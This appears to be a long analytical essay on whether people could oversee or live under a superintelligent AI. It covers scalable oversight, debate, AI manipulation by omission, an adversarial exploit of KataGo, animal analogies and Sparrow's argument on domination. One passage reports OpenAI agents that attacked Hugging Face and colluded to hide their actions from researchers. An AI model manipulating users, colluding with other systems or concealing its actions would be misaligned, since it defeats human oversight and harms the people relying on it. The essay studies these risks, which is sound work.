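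The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Suppose that 1,000 people use a warden and 10 of them are talking to a manipulator. At these rates, the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and deter about 85 people from good ones. If both kinds of error matter equally, it does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. The threshold is lower if manipulation does much more damage than excess caution, and some of the caution in the experiment was harmless, such as offering an assistant a single file instead of a whole folder.

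If the man who is thinking of leaving his assistant installs a warden, and the warden has to understand manipulation at least as well as a superintelligent manipulator does, it will be able to manipulate him too. He would then need another system to watch the warden, and another to watch that one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognise this problem in their own tool, which changed what people chose without making them more aware of manipulation. They describe such a monitor as a second layer of persuasion and want independent auditors to check it.

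The man can escape this regress if a helper much weaker than the manipulator is good enough, because people can test and understand a weak helper more easily. It might be, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 does. Wachowiak and colleagues found some support for this in simulations where AI models played all the parts. A weak helper cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a helper as capable as the manipulator cut it only slightly further, to 10.8%.

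However, the manipulator could not see the warden's advice or practise against it, and the gap in ability between them was far smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often weaker AI systems successfully oversee stronger ones as the gap grows. It measures the gap in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. At a gap of 400 points, the overseers' estimated success rate was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% at catching hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in war games. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

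The same paper studies whether people could oversee a much stronger system through a chain of helpers, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. People would then need to check only the weakest helper. A longer chain makes each step easier but adds more steps that can fail. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

An answer is easiest to check when it comes with its own evidence, as a mathematical proof does. Checking is much harder when the assistant manipulates by leaving something out. The man can check that his father's letters may not transfer cleanly. But to find out whether the assistant left out something more important, he or his warden would have to know what else it could have told him.

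A rival system might supply the missing facts. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. Suppose one assistant tells the man that his letters will not survive the move and another tells him that they will. The assistants can narrow the dispute to something he can check, such as whether a particular letter opens in the new service. He does not have to follow the whole argument, because the honest side needs to expose only one false step.

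*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the mathematics behind this proposal. If both sides argue as well as possible, a judge who can do only modest computation can settle questions far too hard to work out alone. The paper also reports later research in which weak AI judges could oversee stronger systems in some settings but failed when the gap between them became too large. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which also surveys earlier work, similarly reports that stronger models deceive their weaker supervisors more as the gap grows.

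Competition between AI companies can protect people only where the companies' interests conflict. Two competitors have a reason to expose each other's lies, but neither has a reason to tell a user that he might be happier without an AI assistant. Competition also helps less if both assistants run on the same model, or if one is so much more persuasive that it can win an argument even when it is wrong.

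### What happened in Go

Players of the board game Go have faced a superior machine for longer. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a strong Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. The players also tried new moves more often, and these tended to be good, so the players were doing more than copying the machine.

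Expert debaters had gained little from about eight hours of coaching by the AI that beat them. Go players had years to learn from AI, and excellent feedback, because a program could immediately show them how much a move would weaken their position. They also kept playing the game themselves, which may be why they didn't lose skill, as people can when they hand work to a machine. They got better at playing one another, but the best programs remained far stronger than any human in an ordinary game.

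People did find a way to beat some of those programs, with a computer's help. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won over 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing good Go. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

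People could learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. The weakness was also hard to fix. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs against such attacks. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained attack programs still beat all three most of the time.

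The attack on KataGo is good evidence that a system can be far better than people overall and still have a weakness that a person can exploit. It also suggests that the weaker side needs help and access to the system to find one. Professionals had studied superhuman Go programs for years without discovering this weakness. Wang and colleagues found it because they had a copy of KataGo that they could attack as often as they liked and that did not learn from its defeats. A regulator could ask for similar access to an AI assistant before its release, to look for ways to expose manipulation. A superintelligence that kept learning, or whose owners let nobody test it, would be a much harder opponent.

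### Coded language

Groups of people can also adapt without a plan, a computer or any knowledge of how the other side works. Chinese censors remove posts about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989, so some people write "May 35th" instead. When censors restricted the MeToo hashtag in 2018, users wrote "rice bunny", because the Chinese words sound like "me too". In March 2020 censors deleted a magazine interview with Ai Fen, a doctor in Wuhan, about the first weeks of Covid-19. People reposted it in emoji, in Morse code and with the text reversed.

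People evading online censorship get quick feedback, because they can see when a post disappears. Thousands of them try different spellings, and the spellings that get through spread without anyone having to understand the censor's rules. If the censor blocks one phrase, people move to another.

A code is especially hard to block when it uses ordinary words. Suppose that people write a common word 10,000 times a day in its usual sense and 100 times as a code. A censor who blocks the word removes 100 innocent posts for every coded one. To avoid that, the censor has to pay people to read every post that contains it. In 2015 Chaya Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tested this with a program that replaced censored words on the Chinese site Weibo with others that sound the same. The altered posts stayed up about three times as long as the originals, and Chinese readers could still understand them.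 The researchers estimated that the method would add 15 hours of human work a day for the site for each censored word.

Language models have probably weakened this defence, since they can read every post and use context to tell a coded word from an ordinary one. If thousands of strangers can work out a code from context, a model can too, and it may do so faster than people can invent the next one. Friends could agree on a private code that would be harder to break, but only the people they told would understand it. A more capable censor could also leave coded posts up but secretly show them to nobody, so the people who wrote them would get no sign that the code had been broken and would have little reason to change it.

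## What the comparison with zoo animals and pets shows

Gorillas, rats and dogs already live with a species far more intelligent than they are. For over 160 years, writers have compared people's position under superior machines to that of animals under humans. Their choice of animal heavily affects how hopeful the comparison looks.

### From Butler's dogs to Russell's gorillas

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build more of them. But he accepted that machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and his argument gives no reason to expect kindness after that. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and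 said that if people could no longer do this, their servitude had already begun.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky was less hopeful. In Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 Life magazine article, he warned that if computers ever took control, people would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Claude Shannon, who built the mind-reading machine, imagined a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presented this as a warning in August 2026, although Shannon had gone on to say he was rooting for the machines.

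The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans with a wild animal, the gorilla. The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans, and gorillas now have only the future that humans allow them. His "gorilla problem", quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" among much more intelligent machines. Russell explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) that people could lose control by giving a very capable machine a fixed objective that left out something they cared about, even if the machine developed no hostile wishes of its own.

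*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "zookeeper" future, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the "protector god" future, an equally powerful AI lets humans feel in control of their lives and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

Recent writers disagree about which animals people would resemble under a superintelligence. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that a superintelligence could keep people happy using almost none of its resources, perhaps in a "zoo" or Garden of Eden. The animal rights group Rise for Animals fears that AI might farm people instead, because it learns from human writing that intelligence justifies using others (*What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*,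 2026).

Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness without showing which abilities would put people in that position. This is a fair complaint, and part of the trouble is that the comparison combines three separate claims:

- The less intelligent side loses control.
- It cannot understand what the other side does to it.
- Its fate depends on what the other side wants.

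All three are roughly true of gorillas, but one can be true without the others.

### How wild animals have coped with people

Greater intelligence does not always bring control or good predictions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. He calls the comparison with animals "suggestive, but far from airtight". *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide* (Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues, 2016) notes that people often fail to predict much simpler organisms in detail, and that a superintelligence might have the same trouble with us.

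Rats have survived centuries of traps and poison. They are wary of unfamiliar food, they avoid anything that has made them ill, and young rats learn from adults what to eat. Farmers began using the poison warfarin around 1950, and by 1958 rats on a Scottish farm had evolved resistance to it.

But rats survive partly because people seldom try hard enough to get rid of them. On the island of South Georgia, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait between 2011 and 2015, and a survey in 2018 found no rats. Doing the same in London would cost far too much and poison many other animals. A superintelligence might be able to be that thorough with little effort.

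Many mammals avoid people by becoming more active at night. Gaynor, Hojnowski and colleagues, in *The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (2018), combined 76 studies of 62 species on six continents and found that animals were 1.36 times as nocturnal where people disturbed them more. At that rate, an animal that did 50% of its activity at night would do 68% (Los Angeles Times, *All around the world, humans are forcing other mammals*, 2018). It made little difference whether the people were hunting or hiking.

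*Mammal responses to global changes in human activity vary by trophic group* (2024), a later study, found a less consistent pattern in 499 animal populations as human activity changed during the Covid-19 pandemic. On average, the share of activity at night hardly changed (a rise of 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). But in more developed areas, animals became more nocturnal when more people were around, perhaps because they had nowhere else to go.

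These shifts are probably behavioural rather than evolved, since the pandemic changed human activity within months. They work because most people sleep at night. A superintelligence would not sleep, so people would have to find some other part of life it did not watch, such as conversations in a room without phones.

Elephants show how selection works, and how many animals can die in the process. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, both sides killed elephants for ivory, and Gorongosa National Park lost 90% of its elephants, according to PBS's *Extreme ivory poaching led to tuskless elephants in Mozambique*. *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) found that poaching had strongly favoured females born without tusks, whose share of all females rose from about 18% to 51%.

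Tusklessness seems to be fatal to males. A tuskless mother passes the trait to about half her offspring, so of every four calves she conceives, on average one is a tuskless daughter, one a daughter with tusks, one a son with tusks, and one a son who dies before birth. Selection can also act on tusk size. *Illegal tusk harvest and the decline of tusk size* links illegal hunting to smaller tusks for their age in Kenyan elephants.

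Sperm whales seem to have adapted to whalers by learning. Using the logbooks of nineteenth-century American whalers in the North Pacific, Hal Whitehead and colleagues (2021) found that the rate at which whalers harpooned the whales they sighted fell by about 58% within a few years of their arrival in a new area. That was much too fast for selection, and the researchers think whales learned from others that had already met whalers how to escape. But what they learned helped only against sailing ships and rowing boats. Whalers later brought steamships and explosive harpoons, and in the twentieth century they killed more than twice as many sperm whales as in the previous two centuries.

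Other species had no time to adapt in either way. In 1741, European explorers first encountered Steller's sea cow, a slow, several-tonne relative of the manatee. Hunters had apparently killed the last one by 1768.

People could not rely on natural selection to adapt. It would take many generations of about 25 to 30 years each, and it works only if the people who are easiest to exploit die early or have fewer children. They would have to learn, as the whales did. People are much better at learning than whales, but the whales could easily notice that they were being harpooned. A person whose assistant steers him with well-timed messages may never notice it, and so may never learn to resist.

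### What captivity does

An animal in a good zoo has food, a vet and no predators, and this usually helps it live longer. Morgane Tidière and colleagues (2016) compared 59 mammal species and found that over 80% lived longer in zoos than in the wild.

Some species do much worse. Ros Clubb and colleagues reported in 2008 that female African elephants born in European zoos typically lived about 17 years, compared with 56 years for females in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, excluding those that people killed. Clubb and Georgia Mason had earlier found that carnivores that range widely in the wild, such as polar bears, pace more in captivity and lose more of their young. A typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of the smallest area a wild bear uses.

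These comparisons cannot show which part of captivity causes the harm, because a zoo changes an animal's space, diet, company and climate all at once. Susan Mineka and colleagues isolated the effect of control in an experiment published in 1986. They raised some infant rhesus monkeys in cages where the monkeys could get food, water and treats by working levers and chains. A second group got the same things at the same times, regardless of what they did. The monkeys with control later explored an unfamiliar playroom more and got used to a frightening mechanical toy sooner.

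Giant pandas at San Diego Zoo seemed calmer and had lower levels of a stress hormone when they could choose between their exhibit and an indoor bedroom. This is weaker evidence for the value of control, because the open door also gave them more space.

Mineka's monkeys controlled only a few levers, while the researchers controlled everything else, so an animal can apparently benefit from controlling small things even when it has no control over its fate. If people are the same, a superintelligence could make captivity much more bearable by leaving everyday choices to them, as Tegmark's protector god does. But people, unlike monkeys, can also think about their situation as a whole. They can know what they have lost, as the humans in Tegmark's zoo do, and object that nobody consulted them about it.

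Pets usually cope better than zoo animals, partly because people have changed them. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) notes that breeders shaped dogs, sheep and horses to suit human needs. That took many generations, but a superintelligence might get a similar result within one lifetime by persuading people to want what it offers. Their contentment would then be poor evidence that it was treating them well. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people should not want to be pets, however kind the owner.

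### What the keeper wants

Pigs seem to be about as intelligent as dogs, yet people in many countries keep dogs as pets and raise pigs for meat. The size of the gap in intelligence therefore does not determine how the stronger side treats the weaker one. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* also contrasts pets with livestock, and proposes that a superintelligence should have to show that it can treat weaker beings ethically while holding power over them.

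Isaksen and colleagues add two happier comparisons. An adult may deliberately lose to a child at noughts and crosses to keep the child interested, and an expert may coach a novice. Both use their greater ability to help. But parents usually love their children and want them to grow up, and nobody can assume that a superintelligence would feel the same about us.

A superior intelligence could harm people without hating them. Rise for Animals reports Nate Soares's scenario in which AI uses up resources and makes the world uninhabitable for people, with the excuse that it is "nothing personal". A news presenter interviewing him compared this to putting down poison when she finds an ant in her kitchen.

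How the stronger side behaves depends on its incentives as well as its wishes. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a superintelligence is stronger than people, does not share their aims and wants to take what they have. If there are several superintelligences and people can move between them, one that takes too much drives people away and loses future income. Even if people cannot leave, they can threaten to produce only what they need to survive.

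Suppose a baker needs four loaves a day to live and can bake ten. If a stronger neighbour takes every loaf beyond the first four, the baker has no reason to bake more than four, and soon the neighbour gets nothing. If the neighbour takes three and leaves seven, the baker will probably keep baking ten.

This is a good reason to expect restraint from a system that wants what people make. However, the baker's threat doesn't work if the neighbour has an automatic bakery or no use for bread. Butler's hope that machines would be kind because they needed people to build more of them has the same weakness.

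### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that the weaker side could decide what the stronger side wants. Ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants want according to the ants' own concepts. Conitzer leaves aside how the ants could have done this and asks whether it would go well for them. He answers with seven short "memoirs" by ant-aligned humans.

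The first humans build bridges for the ants' colonies and spear anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because they have studied only the tasks that ants understand. The colonies collapse even though the humans continue to do those tasks well.

In the second memoir, humans are free to act on their own initiative and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and drop them beside the ant colonies to spear. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants before the humans spear it. The ants would think this worse than having no humans at all, but nobody could explain it to them, even afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

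In the next three memoirs, the humans have tighter rules and fail each time to stop the fungus that is killing the ants. In one, they study the world in their spare time and identify the fungus, but they still only do the old tasks. In another, they may only give the ants information, and they find it impossible to explain disease to an ant. In the third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants would recognise, so they lead infected ants away from the colony but may not develop an antifungal drug.

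The humans in the sixth memoir may do anything except alter what ants hold sacred, such as the ant hill. They fill many planets with laboratories to keep ants safe. The ants stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist, although they might have liked to live on one if they had accepted a slightly different ant hill.

In the last memoir, a human council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides to send some ants travelling at close to the speed of light, so that they can see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand spaceships would be very different from real ants.

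If the ants reward humans for results that ants can see, such as dead anteaters, humans may start breeding anteaters to kill. The ants could instead allow only methods they understand, but then they would get no antifungal. People face a milder version of this problem when they take medicines they don't understand. They can rely on trials that measure whether patients live longer, and on other people who understand the drugs, but perhaps nobody would understand a drug designed by a superintelligence.

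It is uncertain whether people would ever be in the ants' position. Conitzer considers whether language, culture and help from AI will let people keep extending what they understand. He suspects that some important things would still remain out of reach, and points out that we still find quantum physics unintuitive after a century.

Unlike ants, people can often use or check something they cannot fully grasp. Engineers use quantum physics to design computer chips, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof that is too long for anyone to read. This ability helps much less when people have to decide what they want from options they could never have imagined, which is Conitzer's main concern. He thinks much of today's alignment research suits less extreme systems, such as an AI that is vastly better than people at engineering but worse at some other things.

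### What people have that animals lack

Carlsmith thinks the most important difference is that people build AI. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, but people can control many aspects of an AI system's design and training. Russell wants developers to use this advantage to build machines that defer to people because they are uncertain what people want. As the gap in intelligence grew, AI would probably do more to design its successors, and people would have less influence over each new system. People's early choices would still matter if each system passed them on to the next, but people might not be able to correct them later.

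People also share a language with AI. Unlike a gorilla, which can't ask for a larger forest, a person can tell a system that she would rather make her own decisions, and it can understand her. It could still understand her however intelligent it became, though explaining things to her would get harder. Language also gives a superior intelligence a way to steer people through argument, which humans have never been able to do with animals.

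Records let people learn from events that nobody alive remembers. Someone can look up how many decisions a town council made without AI thirty years ago and see how much has changed, even if each year's change was too small to notice. A growing gap in intelligence would not by itself damage a paper record in a locked archive. But records would stop helping if the only copies were in systems the AI could edit, or if people had to ask the AI what the records meant.

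Laws depend on someone being able to enforce them, so they would probably be the first of these protections to fail. *From Slaves to Synths?* asks whether human law could remain sovereign over machines that plan and act far beyond human comprehension. Rival AI systems might enforce it against one another if they had a reason to. Otherwise, people would have only the kind of legal protection animals have now. For example, humans wrote the international ban on commercial whaling that has protected sperm whales since the 1980s, and they could repeal it.

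## Whether dependence on a benevolent AI would be acceptable

Suppose a superintelligence has taken control and treats people well. The man who once thought of leaving his AI assistant can no longer switch to a rival service, because one system runs the assistants, hospitals, buses and courts. His mother is healthy at 97, and nobody in his town is poor. The system nearly always lets people do as they like, but it could stop them at any moment, and they could do nothing about it.

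### The case for accepting its care

In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build a global "AI nanny". It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and control many robots, and it would stop anyone from building catastrophically dangerous technology. It would also work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Goertzel reasoned that people may need a long time to learn how to create a much greater intelligence safely, and that without the nanny somebody might carelessly create one first.

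Goertzel's AI nanny would have built-in goals that discourage it from changing them or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. These limits make the nanny more attractive than an ordinary dictator, but people would have no way to enforce them and would have to trust the nanny to judge what a strong majority would oppose.

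Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people will not be able to keep AI submissive, so it will have to care about them. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. The only model he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'*).

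But a baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her out of bed at three in the morning, but it has no say in where the family lives. Mothers also face some outside pressure to care for their babies. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton himself mentioned this pressure alongside instinct. If a mother neglects her baby, a grandmother or a social worker may step in, but nobody could step in against an AI more powerful than everyone else.

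Hinton said he did not know how developers could build such instincts. Later, in September 2026, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A month after that, he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code (EconoTimes, *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*). He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*), so his proposal is probably best read as advice for a situation he would prefer to avoid.

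Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) assumes that people have already solved the problems of controlling AI and governing the world. Bostrom asks whether people could still live well if machines did everything better than they did, and thinks they probably could.

The case for accepting an AI's care is strongest when we compare that care with life today. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them after long illnesses. If a benevolent AI could prevent most of those deaths, refusing its help would mean letting those people die. A woman whose child was dying might not care much whether people or an AI ran the buses. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has said that people should want to be "the family pet", with someone always looking after them.

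### Sparrow's argument from domination

Robert Sparrow thinks people should refuse this bargain even if the AI would be kind. His argument, set out in Sparrow (2023), *Friendly AI will still be our master*, relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's "republican" theory of freedom, which has nothing to do with the American party. Many people think they are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. Pettit thinks they also have to be safe from anyone who could stop them at will. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

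1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. It can interfere in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can impose it without having to consider what the other person wants or thinks. A tax office that takes part of a man's wages has to follow rules that he and other voters can change, while a gangster who takes the same amount follows only his own wishes.

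Sparrow's argument then goes like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while someone else dominates them.
3. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, and they could not stop it.
4. It would still have this power if it were friendly.
5. People should therefore not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), Frank Lovett and Pettit use slave masters in the American South and husbands in nineteenth-century Britain and America to explain why kindness does not remove dependence. Some were kind and others cruel. A wife with a kind husband was better off, but she could do as she pleased only while he remained well disposed. If he changed his mind, the law would do little to protect her.

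Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it. This is his answer to the possible objection that a friendly AI's power would not be arbitrary, because it would interfere only when this was good for people. Pettit wants people to be able to contest any decision the government makes, and to speak for themselves when they do.

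A superintelligence might ask people what they want and then find the best way to achieve it, which is roughly what Stuart Russell hopes for. Sparrow agrees that AI can often be useful in this way. But he thinks people are free under a government only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify its decisions to them and they can stop it if they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it.

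Suppose the man objects to a new bus route, and the system listens to him for an hour, admits that he is right and changes the route. His objection succeeded only because the system chose to act on it. If it had wanted to keep the route, it could have ignored him or persuaded him to accept it. An AI can already out-persuade champion debaters, so people's acceptance of a superintelligence's reasons would be weak evidence that the reasons were good.

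Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence, since they would have a strong reason to please it, as dogs work to please their owners. They would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it would react.

He adds that people could not meet a superintelligence as equals because they would not be its equals, but this confuses inequality of ability with inequality of power. A patient may be in awe of a brilliant surgeon without being at her mercy. Lovett and Pettit avoid this confusion by counting fear or deference only if it comes from the other party's power to interfere.

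The test could also miss real domination. Sparrow assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships, but a superintelligence could probably make people feel like its equals, perhaps by sometimes letting them win an argument.

### An AI that could never want to harm anyone

Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people pushes republican ideas about liberty "to their limits". He argues that an AI that simply never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI's design made it *impossible* for it ever to want to harm them.

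He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. If they could, they might make a mistake permanent, because the AI's idea of people's interests could differ from their own and would never change. He also thinks it unclear whether something with such limits would still be an agent, and so genuinely intelligent.

The worry about agency is the weakest of these. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody doubts that they are agents. Pettit's theory also leaves room for such an AI. According to *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017), he accepts that a psychological limit can prevent someone from dominating others if it disables them as a phobia does. For example, a man too afraid of water to go near a swimming pool has no power to hold the swimmers under, even if he would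 like to.

An AI that was unable to want to harm people might not dominate them by threatening harm. But if a company could remove that limit with a software update, the company would dominate everyone instead. The AI could also still interfere with people for their own good, for example by cancelling a man's climbing holiday because it thinks he is too old for mountains. Pettit counts this as domination too, because the AI would be imposing its own view of the man's interests on him.

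An AI that could never override people would not dominate them, but it also could not stop them from building something catastrophic, which is what Goertzel wanted his AI nanny to do.

### Whether anyone is free from domination

The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that Pettit asks for something nobody can have. Any individual, however powerful, is at risk from a group of others acting together. The state can protect people from such groups, but then the citizens must be strong enough to control the state, and citizens that strong could also crush any one of them.

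Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. None of them can overpower him alone, but any two together can. All three happen to be kind, so he does what he likes. Simpson argues that on Pettit's theory they still dominate him, because he would lose his freedom if two of them stopped being kind.

He then describes a Dalit, a man from the group once called "untouchable", drawing water from a village well that higher castes also use. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Suppose that everyone in the village now sincerely rejects caste, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. According to Pettit's theory, he is still not free, because only his neighbours' moral convictions prevent them from attacking him. Simpson concludes that the theory is wrong and that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue. Carter (2019), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*,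 similarly argues that if merely possible constraints take away freedom, unfreedom is everywhere.

This would damage Sparrow's argument. If the man at the well can be free because his neighbours are decent, perhaps people could be free under a decent superintelligence.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group does not have the power to attack someone just because its members would be strong enough together. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours would be strong enough to overpower her. But both would have to want to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need a shared plan. A would-be attacker cannot easily look for a partner, because most people he asked would be horrified. So random pairs of neighbours do not dominate her.

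Lovett and Pettit's contrasting example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them tells a Black customer to leave, the rest will help to throw him out. They dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee in peace. Lovett and Pettit accept that citizens need a similar readiness to act together against a government that abandons democracy. But they argue that the norms and organisations that make this possible also make it harder for citizens to gang up on one person.

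This is a good defence of the idea that people can be free among others, though it does not fully answer the case of the well, because villagers who all know one another could quickly make a plan. It does not extend to a superintelligence, which would not need a partner. Dividing power among several AI systems would help only if they found it hard to join forces. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had worked out how to collaborate and hide what they were doing from researchers.

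For example, suppose that people have three AI guardians, that any two could overpower them, and that each has a 10% chance of turning hostile at some point. If the guardians are independent of one another, the chance that at least two turn hostile is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If they are copies of the same system and always turn together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single guardian.

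Simpson's view would not make it safe to rely on a superintelligence either. Even if freedom can rest on another's good character, as Simpson holds, people would still need grounds for believing in that character. The man at the well has known his neighbours all his life, and they need his help as he needs theirs, but nobody has a relationship like that with a superintelligence.

### Parents, states and care homes

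Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. He imagines a future in which AI has made humanity rich, decadent and afraid of the rest of the galaxy, and people decide to destroy or subdue every other civilisation before it can threaten them. A friendly AI would stop them, but only if it were able to act against human interests. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is clearly better, so people should want as much freedom as they can have while leaving a good AI able to stop them when it should.

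Luck also points out that Sparrow's argument applies to God. Even a perfectly good God could interfere in people's lives at will, and nobody could overthrow him. If the argument works, people should hope that God does not exist. He expects many people to reject that conclusion, but some would accept it. The writer Christopher Hitchens compared living under God to living in a "celestial North Korea".

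The galactic example shows that preventing an atrocity can justify some domination, but it is less clear that domination could be justified over a man's holidays. Luck also assumes that the AI would interfere for the right reasons. People who could not understand its reasons could not tell it from an AI that interfered for the wrong ones. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

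Luck gives parenting as an everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives would also deprive the children of care and closeness. She wants families to have as little domination as good care allows, which is a sensible standard for an AI too.

But parental power is supposed to end. Good parents let a child choose her clothes at four and her friends at ten, and by the time she is an adult the law treats her decisions as her own. Until then, teachers, relatives and courts can protect her. Luck agrees that adults should not have to accept everything that children have to accept. An AI that looked after people forever would be more like parents who never let their daughter leave home.

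Dependence on a state differs in another way. The man may rely on a state pension for his food, but an official who dislikes him cannot stop the payments. The law entitles him to the money, a tribunal can order the official to pay, and he and other pensioners can vote against a government that tries to change the law. Lovett and Pettit admit that this kind of control may fail where the authorities intimidate people, or where people have become so comfortable and indifferent that they don't protest. A benevolent AI could easily have this second effect without intending to weaken people.

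Even near-total dependence can be tolerable. A frail woman in a care home could not stop a nurse from withholding her dinner, but her son visits on Sundays, inspectors arrive without warning, and the nurse could lose her job. The woman is fairly safe because other people have the power to act for her. If a superintelligence ran the home, the inspectorate and the courts, her son could do no more to protect her than she could.

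### The contented captive

Suppose that after twenty years of the AI's care, 95% of people say they are happy with it. That would seem to be a strong reply to Sparrow, who might then appear to be objecting on behalf of people who are content.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster explained what is wrong with this answer. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an "adaptive preference", a want that has changed to fit what a person can get, though the person didn't choose to change it. The fox no longer wants the grapes, but that doesn't show that keeping them out of reach does it no harm. Elster therefore doubted that we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, since the society may have helped to produce those wants.

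The fox's preference changes without help from anyone else. A superintelligence could do much more by shaping people's wants deliberately, through thousands of small conversations. Some arithmetic shows what this would do to the survey. Say that 95% of people would report being happy if the arrangement were good for them. If only 40% would do so if it were bad, then hearing that someone is happy multiplies the odds that it is good by

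$$\frac{0.95}{0.40} \approx 2.4.$$

But if the system can get 95% of people to say they are happy either way, the ratio is 1, and the survey provides no evidence.

Their happiness could still be real, and the arrangement could still be good. People often adapt in ways that are good for them. A painter who goes blind and comes to love music is not deceiving herself, and most people grow up liking the food their parents cooked. We would need evidence beyond the survey to answer either question.

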